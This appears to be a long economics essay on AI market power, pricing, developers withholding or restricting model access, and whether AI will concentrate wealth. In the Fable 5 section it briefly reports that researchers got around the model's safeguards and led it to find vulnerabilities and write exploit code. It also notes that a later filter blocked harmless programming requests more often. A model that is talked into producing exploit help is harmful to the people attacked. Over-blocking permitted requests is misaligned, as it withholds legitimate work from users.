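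An owner that wanted to balance profits against stable employment would initially charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers. Even so, Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a powerful AI company would usually do the most good by not exploiting its market power, because high prices already limit access too much. If competition has brought prices close to cost, however, there is little to gain from making AI even cheaper, and protecting workers from sudden change becomes relatively more important.

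Lehr and Restrepo assume that demand grows quickly as the price falls, with an elasticity of 3, so an owner interested only in profit would charge $26.40 even though the worker costs $40. Under the same assumption, an owner with costs of $2 would charge only about $3, because it would sell roughly 2,400 times as much work at that price as at $40.

That is hard to believe for many tasks. A hospital doesn't need 2,400 times as many discharge summaries, however cheap they are. For such work, an owner would charge close to the cost of the customer's best alternative. But a software company might find uses for a hundred times as much programming, so a low price could earn the owner more than a high one.

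### Two monopolies in a row

The company selling a service to the final customer has often bought AI from another company. If each company in the chain has market power, each adds its own margin, and the customer may pay more than a single monopolist would charge.

Suppose a medical AI service costs 20 per unit to produce, and demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units sold. One firm that makes both the model and the application earns a profit of (*P* − 20) × *Q*, or (80 − *Q*) × *Q*. Its highest possible profit is 1,600, which it earns by selling 40 units at a price of 60.

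Now suppose one monopolist makes the model and another makes the application. If the developer charges *w* per unit, the application company maximises its profit by selling (100 − *w*) / 2 units. The developer therefore earns (*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*) / 2, which is highest when *w* is 60. At that charge, the application company sells 20 units at a price of 80. The developer earns 800 and the application company 400, so together they earn less than the single firm even though customers pay more. Economists call this double marginalisation. With a third monopolist in the chain, the price would rise to 90.

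The two firms could avoid the problem by merging, which would lower the price to 60. This is an argument for letting companies such as Google operate in several layers, although a merged firm may also try to exclude rival application companies. The developer could instead sell each unit at its cost of 20 and charge an access fee of up to 1,600. The application company would then charge customers 60.

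A cap on the usage fee would therefore help customers here, even if the developer took all the profit through an access fee. It doesn't help them in Athey and Scott Morton's model because the access fee there reduces the number of firms. Before capping one fee, a regulator needs to know whether the other fee would drive firms out of the market.

The AI supply chain has few complete monopolies, so the real effect is smaller than in this example. Firms in a layer with strong competition charge little more than their costs.

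### Recent prices

So far, prices look much more competitive than monopolistic, at least for models that have close substitutes. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, about a month after announcing the model (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost suggests it did so because Luna, at the old price, would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

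OpenAI priced the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the same as the model it replaced, so competition hadn't forced it to cut the price. Cheaper models still limit what a developer can charge for its best one. In September, *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) put mid-tier models at 90% of the capability of the leading ones for a sixth of the cost.

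Average prices have fallen quickly too. From October to November, customers' paid use of large models rose by 79% while the average price per token fell by 39%, so their spending grew by only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average gives more weight to models that people use more, so it can fall when customers choose cheaper models, even if developers don't cut their prices.

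Suppose customers buy 50 million tokens at $10 per million and 50 million at $1, for an average of $5.50. The next month they again buy 50 million of the expensive tokens, but 130 million of the cheap ones. The average drops 36%, to $3.50, although neither price has changed. A similar shift toward cheaper tokens may explain much of November's fall. On OpenRouter, 83% of paid models kept the same list price all month, and the remaining models had 129 price cuts and 123 rises, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026).

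*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell this year while the cost of renting AI chips rose. Strong competition among model developers and a continuing shortage of chips would produce this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that developers' margins are shrinking, because better software can produce more tokens from the same chip. Higher rental prices also don't prove that chip owners are acting as monopolists, since many competing owners can charge more when demand exceeds supply.

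### What profits and losses reveal

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how quickly a growing developer can move between profit and loss. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter to $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Price cuts on new models and discounts to customers reduced revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3%.

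Costs explain more of the change than price cuts do. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) attributes Anthropic's loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing and a $2 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations. Computing and infrastructure costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company expects long-term computing contracts to replace some of the more expensive short-term ones.

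OpenAI's losses are much larger. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to reported accounts that the newsletter capefearadvisors discusses in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of its $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft. So a developer can charge its customers a lot and still make no profit if most of the money goes to its suppliers.

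These losses are good evidence that neither company was collecting large monopoly profits overall at the time. They don't show that customers were paying less than the cost of running the models, because the accounts also include the costs of research, training and preparing for growth. To tell whether a price is below marginal cost, an official would need to know the cost of serving one more request.

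Losses are also weak evidence of what a developer will charge later. It may expect its costs to fall, or it may be selling at a loss to attract customers it can charge more once they depend on it. In the earlier example, the supplier could overcharge the hospital by up to $300,000, the cost of moving to a rival. Competing suppliers might therefore offer discounts that large to win the contract.

If the hospital understands this and bargains well, it gets an upfront discount that makes up for what it will overpay later. It does worse if it ignores the cost of leaving when it signs, or if that cost turns out to be higher than anyone expected. A supplier that raises prices only for existing customers, while still offering discounts to new ones, is probably taking advantage of how hard it is for existing customers to leave. If prices rise for everyone after a rival closes, weaker competition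 is a more likely cause, although an official should first check whether computing has become more expensive.

Both kinds of fee already exist. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A subscription works partly like an access fee. If a government capped token prices, a developer could require business customers to buy a subscription first, so an official who monitored only token prices might miss an increase in the total bill.

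### How much innovators have kept in the past

The strongest historical evidence for the optimists is a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* estimated that American companies kept about 2% of the benefit from new technology as extra profit between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices, as competitors copied or improved on the original products.

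In the invoice example, 2% of the $38 saving is 76 cents, so the AI would cost about $2.76 an hour, far below the $30 or $40 a monopolist could charge. Recent price cuts by developers facing cheap rivals fit this pattern.

But the 2% is an average over thousands of innovations, most of which rivals could eventually copy. It doesn't rule out a much larger share for a company that keeps others from catching up. It also leaves out money that goes to owners of scarce inputs, such as chips or sites with a power supply, who didn't create the innovation. If AI were worth $10 trillion a year to the world, even 2% would be $200 billion in annual profit, nearly three times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

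Nordhaus's estimate also makes it harder to decide how tightly to limit AI prices. Athey and Scott Morton warn that limiting profits too much could weaken the incentive to develop better AI. If developers would keep only about 2% of the benefit anyway, a strict cap might discourage research without saving customers much. But a cap could save customers a great deal and still leave the developer a large reward if it has a lasting lead and can keep half the benefit.

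## Recognising when access is refused, restricted or tilted

A gatekeeper can do harm without raising prices. The bridge owner in the first example could hold up the rival baker's flour until noon or turn back the newspaper's van, and anyone who looked only at the tolls would miss both. Similar conduct in AI is hard to judge because it could nearly always have an innocent explanation. The table lists five kinds of conduct to look for.

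| Conduct | Sign | Legitimate reason | Evidence that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a customer | The developer closes an account or cuts capacity at short notice | Too little computing; misuse | Whether similar customers that don't compete with the developer kept their service |
| Giving some customers better models or earlier access | Partners get a model months before their rivals | Safety testing with a small group | Written criteria, and whether everyone who met them got in |
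| Favouring one's own product | The owner's application has connections that outside ones can't get | Security | Whether outsiders who pass the same security checks get the same connections |
| Using customers' activity to compete with them | The developer copies a customer's successful product | The idea was obvious or public | Records of who saw the customer's data, and when work on the copy began |
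| Tying one product to another | Customers can't buy one product without the other | The two cost less or work better together | What the first product costs alone, and whether buyers can easily find that offer |

A developer's use of its customers' activity to compete with them is the hardest practice to detect from outside. If a legal-software company buys ten times as many tokens as it did six months ago, the developer can tell from the bill, without reading any of the customer's data, that legal software is worth entering. A contract that forbids training on the customer's text may not cover this. In 2022 the European Commission had a similar concern about Amazon, which could see the sales of independent sellers on its marketplace while competing with them. Amazon promised to stop using the sellers' non-public data for its own retail business.

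Tying can be easier to spot. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 for allegedly misleading customers when it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 and raised the price of a personal plan by about 45%. Microsoft still sold a cheaper plan without Copilot, but the regulator alleged that subscribers learned of it only when they began to cancel. The case was not about tying as such, but if the regulator was right, many people paid for an AI product without knowing they could refuse it.

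### When excluding a rival pays

Excluding other companies is often less profitable than it looks. The medical AI service from the previous section costs 20 per unit to produce and faces demand of *P* = 100 − *Q*. Suppose one developer has the only suitable model, and many application companies compete to sell the service without adding any cost. The developer charges them 60 per unit, they sell 40 units at the same price, and the developer earns a profit of 1,600. If it shuts them all out and sells the service itself, its most profitable price is still 60 and it earns the same profit.

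Economists call this the single-monopoly-profit argument. The supply chain contains only one monopoly profit, and the upstream firm can already take it through its price. Exclusion may even cost it money. If one application company's design is worth 10 more per unit to every customer, the developer can charge 65, sell 45 units and earn 2,025. Shutting that company out would cost the developer 425.

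The argument fails if the developer can't take the profit through the price it charges for the model. Suppose a regulator caps that price at 30. The application companies then sell 70 units at 30, and the developer earns only 700. If the cap doesn't cover the finished service, the developer can refuse them access, charge patients 60 and earn 1,600 again. So a price cap can give the developer a new reason to exclude application companies, unless the regulator also protects their access.

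Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole explain another failure in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007). Foreclosure means using control of an input or channel to keep rivals out of another market. In their account, the developer has trouble collecting its monopoly profit because buyers can't trust it to restrict how much it sells to their competitors.

Suppose the developer offers 20 units to each of two application companies, for a total of 40 and a market price of 60 per unit. The first company pays 1,200 for its 20 units, the amount it expects to sell them for. The developer can now earn more by secretly selling the second company 30 units instead of 20. The price then falls to 50, and the first company loses 200.

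Companies that expect this won't pay 1,200. In Rey and Tirole's solution, each buys about 27 units, the price is about 47, and the developer earns roughly 1,420. If the developer deals with only one company, or sells only through its own application, its profit returns to 1,600 and customers pay 60 again. The developer excludes the other company to protect its monopoly profit from its own temptation to sell more. This motive disappears if every buyer can see the terms and the developer can't change them, but large AI customers often negotiate private discounts.

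A developer may also fear that a customer will become a rival. Suppose that supplying the company with the better design gives it a 30% chance of building its own model, which would cut the developer's profit by 1,000 a year for three years. The expected loss is 900, so the developer would give up 425 if refusing to supply the company for one year could prevent this. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman analysed this motive in 2002, in work on how a monopolist can use tying to keep future competitors out. The motive fits AI well because an application company learns what its users want and can use that knowledge to train a model.

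All these motives for exclusion depend on the developer having market power. If it has close competitors, turning a customer away mostly sends business to them.

### Windsurf and the rules about who may buy

In June 2025 Varun Mohan, head of the coding company Windsurf, wrote that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a TechCrunch event that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

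Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf, which gave Anthropic another possible motive. That motive is less likely because Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, which also competed with Claude Code. The computing shortage was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Windsurf in particular. In July, after OpenAI's deal had collapsed, the coding company Cognition bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. This timing suggests that Anthropic had restricted access mainly because OpenAI was planning to buy Windsurf.

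Windsurf had alternatives. It promoted Google's Gemini at a discount, had released its own coding models in May, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. The cut still hurt Windsurf because some programmers chose a coding tool for the model inside it. Windsurf had a few days to adjust, and the hospital in the earlier example would need far longer to change suppliers.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025, according to Wired, after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code. Anthropic said OpenAI could still test the models for safety and compare their performance. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing products, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

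Developers have a good reason for rules against competing products, since a competitor could otherwise train a cheaper model on their models' answers. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that a broad ban on competing products could cover almost any customer. If a developer launches a tool for lawyers, every legal-software company that uses its model may suddenly be in breach. A ban on training rival models would address copying without affecting those companies. An official should therefore ask whether the developer enforces its rule against companies that copy its model or against companies that merely sell to the same customers.

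Some AI companies also restrict access by country. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company more than 50% owned by companies from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China, wherever that company operates. A Singapore company with a 51% Chinese parent, for example, lost access. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

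That cost suggests the security concern was sincere, but a company trying to prevent future competition would also give up sales today. Better evidence is that Anthropic's rule applies equally to a Chinese bank and a Chinese AI laboratory, which fits a concern about government control of companies better than a plan aimed at rival developers.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta's case involves access to customers rather than to a model. In October 2025 it changed the terms on which businesses connect to WhatsApp. From January 2026, the new terms barred companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. A bank or hotel could still use AI to answer its customers.

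Meta said that chatbots strained a WhatsApp system designed for ordinary business messages, and that people could find rival assistants in app stores and on the web. If strain was the problem, Meta might have solved it without a ban by limiting the number of messages or charging enough to cover their cost. It is less clear whether rivals needed WhatsApp. ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a messaging service of its own, but a little-known newcomer may find it much harder to persuade people to install another app.

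In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. In February 2026, the European Commission told Meta that it had provisionally found a breach of competition law and intended to impose temporary measures. Meta said in March that it would let rival assistants use WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee. None of these steps settled whether Meta had broken the law.

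A fee can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. If an assistant earns 1 cent per reply and WhatsApp charges 5 cents to deliver it, the assistant's developer loses 4 cents on every reply. One test is whether Meta's own assistant would make money if it paid the same fee. If it wouldn't, an equally efficient rival can't survive on WhatsApp.

### The 19 days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that sent questions on some topics to an older model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

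This is a clear example of giving some customers a better model. The safety reason is plausible, because a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The group also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have financial ties to Anthropic. These companies run many of the systems that need defending, so their inclusion isn't by itself evidence of favouritism. It would be more worrying if Anthropic had turned down a smaller cloud company that met the same security standards.

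Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export-control order to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

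Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Using this method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

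A senior government official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed Anthropic's response to the problem, which the official said had damaged trust. Some reports also mentioned fears that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos 5, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) noted that these reports relied on anonymous sources.

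On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) noted that the administration hadn't publicly explained how it was choosing the approved organisations. A company left off the list therefore couldn't tell whether it had failed a security test or lacked the right contacts, while a competitor on the list had access to the strongest cybersecurity model in the world.

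The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

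Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The product was therefore slightly more restricted than before when customers regained access.

Competition soon affected access as well. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was worried about computing capacity. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans, at half the normal usage limits. The programmer Willison (2026) thought, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. If he was right, Anthropic had more choice than its worry about capacity suggested. A rival's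 product could help Anthropic's customers in this case, but it couldn't have made Fable 5 legal to sell in June.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic began with a refusal by the company, which wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

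On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and told other contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes wider orders that permanently banned Anthropic's products at all federal agencies and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even for work unrelated to the military.

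Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In March, a judge in California blocked the government's actions while the case continued. In August, the court found that the designation challenged there was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court called the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

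In April the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, refusing to suspend it after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. That plan is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger, though replacing software throughout a military takes time.

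Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants". On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps updating a closed model.

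Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Company or state at the gate

In June, the government stopped Anthropic from selling. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to give the government the unrestricted use it wanted. A customer of a closed American model therefore needs the consent of both the developer and the government, since either can block access.

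These two cases suggest that the American state holds a stronger position than AI companies, at least those based in the United States. Anthropic's refusal affected some uses by one customer, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Hegseth's directive. The government's order in June affected every user of Fable 5 in the world, and Anthropic could do little except comply and negotiate.

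The developer's power matters despite the state's, because the developer decides who gets access when the government isn't paying attention, which is most of the time. Most customers also have less leverage than the Pentagon, and Anthropic can turn away a small software company without a court ever reviewing the decision.

Foreign customers depend on both gatekeepers and have little influence over either. After the June shutdown, some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to secure its own AI. Governments could also use open-weight models, which Grogan argues give a state the most control because a government with its own copy doesn't depend on a vendor's policies or finances. Such a copy would have helped the Pentagon avoid Anthropic's conditions, and it would protect a European ministry from a sudden American order. It wouldn't help a company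 whose own government bans the model, or a user who needs something better than the best open model.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer can also keep a model entirely for itself, and the leading laboratories already have models they don't sell. Safety is one possible reason, and it was also Anthropic's reason for limiting Mythos 5 to a small group.

An owner can also have commercial reasons not to sell access to its model. Suppose an hour of the model's work costs $2 in computing, and competition holds the price at $10. If the owner can use the same hour to write software that earns it $25, it makes $23 instead of $8. While computing is scarce, it does better by keeping the model to itself. Strong competition between AI sellers makes keeping the model more attractive, because it lowers what they earn from customers.

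The single-monopoly-profit argument suggests that a developer will still sell a lot of AI. Thousands of customers know about uses that the developer has never thought of, and the developer can charge them for some of the value those uses create. The argument is weaker if customers could copy the model by training on its answers, or if the developer's own AI can learn a new industry quickly.

The owner would then compete with other companies instead of supplying them. An accounting firm that once worried about the price of AI would have to worry about an AI developer preparing accounts for half what the firm charges. Price caps and rules on equal treatment of customers wouldn't help the firm, because the developer would have no AI customers to overcharge or mistreat. The problem also wouldn't show up in market shares based on AI sales.

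A developer that uses each model for six months before selling it leaves its customers as far behind as a rival laboratory with a six-month lag, which is a large handicap when progress is fast. An official could look for such a delay by comparing when a model finished training with when it went on sale, and by asking how much of the developer's computing serves customers. Government orders can still apply to a model kept internal, since the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

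Safety can justify keeping a model internal, because a company can watch a few hundred employees much more closely than millions of customers. How those employees use the model is the best evidence of whether safety is the real reason. The safety explanation is convincing if they use it mainly to test safeguards, but much less convincing if they use it to build products that compete with those of the company's customers.

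## Estimating who ends up with the income and wealth

Wealth could concentrate even if nobody had a monopoly on AI. In the earlier example, a $30-an-hour bookkeeper lost work to AI sold at cost for $3 an hour. Perhaps $2.50 of that $3 pays for chips, buildings, land and electricity, and 50 cents pays the people who run the data centre. Workers' income from an hour of bookkeeping would then fall from $30 to 50 cents.

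The other $27 stays with the customers. Most of it becomes wages if they spend it on haircuts and nursing, but it goes to the owners of machines, chips, energy and land if they spend it on things that machines also make. The outcome therefore depends on the share of people's wants that machines can supply without human help, and on who owns the machines.

### How easily machines replace people

In economics, capital is everything productive besides labour, such as machines, buildings and software. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the fraction that goes to workers. Building more machines doesn't always raise the capital share, because it also reduces what each machine earns.

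Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. A constant-elasticity production function assumes that this number stays the same however many machines there are. It implies that

capital share / labour share = starting ratio × *k*^((*e* − 1)/*e*)

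where *e* is the elasticity and *k* is how many times larger capital per worker has become. If capital starts with one third of income, the starting ratio is ½. If capital per worker then grows sixteenfold and *e* is 2, the new ratio is ½ × √16 = 2, so capital receives two thirds of income. The table compares three elasticities.

| Elasticity | Output per worker | Capital share | Wage | Owners' total income |
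|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 3% | 2.1 times | down 87% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 33% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 67% | 2 times | 8 times |

When the elasticity is 0.5, machine owners end up poorer because there are too few people to make good use of the extra machines. When it is 2, the owners receive eight times as much. Wages roughly double in both cases, so the labour share is a poor guide to how well workers live. In the bottom row, it falls by half while each worker can buy twice as much.

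The table varies only the amount of capital, but AI also changes what machines can do. The economist Paul Krugman notes that David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, came to believe that new machinery could reduce wages even while total output grew.

For example, suppose the elasticity is still 2 and a technology doubles capital's share from one third to two thirds without raising output at first. Wages fall by half. They recover as people build more machines, but only return to their old level once capital per worker has grown 6.25 times, which takes about 38 years at 5% a year. Once capital per worker has grown sixteenfold, wages are 50% higher than before the technology arrived. Workers as a group can therefore gain in the long run even though many spend most of their careers worse off.

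### Trammell and Patel's argument

The best-known argument that AI will concentrate wealth is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. It starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that inequality tends to grow across generations because rich people save more and earn higher returns, and that only strong redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts the process.

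Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that accumulating capital has lowered returns and raised wages, because a hammer is worth less when there aren't enough people to use it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States.

They expect this to change under full automation, when machines are abundant and can make every good or a close substitute. They don't predict when that will happen. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date just after 2100 for machines that could do all human work, with a 25% chance by 2058. The survey predates much of the recent progress.

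Once machines no longer need workers, nearly all income goes to owners of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The US figure would probably rise above 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and robots don't make a cheap house more productive. They do make company shares more productive, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9.

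Differences in saving and returns could widen the wealth gap between families every year. If one family's wealth grows by 7% a year and another's by 5%, the first will be 6.6 times as rich after a century, even if they start with equal wealth. Today the second family can also earn wages, which rise as capital accumulates. Under full automation, wages would do little to help it keep up.

Rich people can earn higher returns partly because some investments are closed to everyone else. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Only large investors can afford to hire experts to examine a private company.

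Trammell and Patel's example was xAI, whose shares ordinary savers couldn't buy directly in 2025. Savers can now buy shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns xAI, but years of growth had already made early owners rich before the two companies listed. At the offering price, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had shares worth about $20 billion, though they have pledged to give most of that away. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could also narrow the gap in returns by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

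Inheritance would also matter more. Parents now pass on skills and education as well as money, and a child with no inheritance can build up savings from wages. If wages were a tiny part of income, a person's wealth would depend on how much their parents owned, how many children they had and how much they passed on. Families could use trusts to stop an heir from spending the fortune. In the United States, charitable foundations must spend 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 20% would still grow quickly.

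Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. They would lose this main way of catching up if the same equipment ran just as well without workers. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

Extreme inequality doesn't require all of these steps. Trammell and Patel think the income Gini coefficient might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Unequal saving and returns would make it keep rising. They propose a global progressive tax on capital as a remedy.

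### How far the labour share could fall

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026), Albrecht accepted that AI could raise capital's share of income but argued that the share might stop at 60 or 70%. For it to reach 100%, machines would have to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital would have to grow without limit relative to labour.

Capital grows only while new machines earn enough to cover depreciation (their yearly loss of value) and give savers the return they want, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5% a year. AI hardware could depreciate by 30% a year, because each new generation makes the last one obsolete. New machines would then have to earn at least 33% of their price every year, however many machines already existed.

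In the example with an elasticity of 2, how high the capital share goes depends on the depreciation rate. Suppose machines first earn 60% of their price each year. This return falls as people build more machines, but never below a third of its starting level, or 20%. If depreciation is 10% and savers want 4% after depreciation, investors need 14%, so they keep building forever and the capital share approaches 100%. If depreciation is 30%, they stop when the return falls to 34%, by which time capital per worker has grown about eightfold. The capital share then stays at 59%.

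Rapid obsolescence may slow accumulation less than this suggests. If last year's robot lost value because this year's does the same work for 30% less, the same spending buys more machine work each year, so the amount of work machines can do may keep growing even when spending on them doesn't.

Trammell's later essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), suggests another answer to Albrecht. If the labour share settles at less than 5%, inequality would be much the same as if it fell to zero. The same is true if wages remain a large part of income only because a few star performers earn enormous sums. This answer doesn't cover a broadly shared labour share of 30 or 40%, which Albrecht's argument leaves quite possible.

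### Whether people will keep paying for people

Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will still want things from other people. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% now, while new kinds of work, including podcasting, have appeared. He expects people to prefer human art, conversation and companionship even if machines can produce flawless versions.

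Trammell argues that even a mild preference for human services could have a large effect on workers' share of spending. In one of his examples, machine-made goods can give people up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but each extra one adds less than the last. By his formula, workers receive 9% of all spending when each person has one unit of machine-made goods and one of human services. If machine-made goods become five times as plentiful, workers receive 52%, and at ten times they receive 99%, because people then have so many machine-made goods that they would rather spend their money on human services such as concerts.

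But Trammell doubts this, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers, but people then invented cars and smartphones. AI could invent new products much faster. Human services also take time to enjoy, so someone might turn down even a free concert if a machine-made experience were much better.

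Differences in saving also shift spending away from human services. A person who is content with a comfortable house and live music may save little, while one who wants to explore space may reinvest almost everything. Over time, the second person would own more of the world's wealth and control more of the spending. Trammell concludes that the preference for human services will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it.

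The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks concert singers are the wrong example. He argues in *What will be scarce?* that as people get richer, they spend more on things whose value depends on human involvement. AI might do a doctor's paperwork and work out the diagnosis, while patients still pay a doctor to explain it and comfort them. Many ordinary jobs could survive this way.

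Imas described an experiment on this preference to Patel in June 2026. People offered real money for an art print made by either a person or an AI. They offered much more for the human's print than for the AI's when only one copy existed. With 500 copies, offers for the human's print fell a lot, while offers for the AI's didn't change. This suggests that people pay for a connection with a particular person. The experiment doesn't show how much of their income they would spend that way, and Imas says economists lack the data to find out.

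Thompson also asked why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had everything they wanted. Trammell and Patel clarified in January that wages might be very high even under full automation, so they are not predicting that everyone without capital will be poor. Patel objects to the inequality itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doesn't share that objection if everyone lives well and the political system is stable. But he points out that people with neither capital nor useful labour would depend on redistribution or charity, since even cheap goods cost something.

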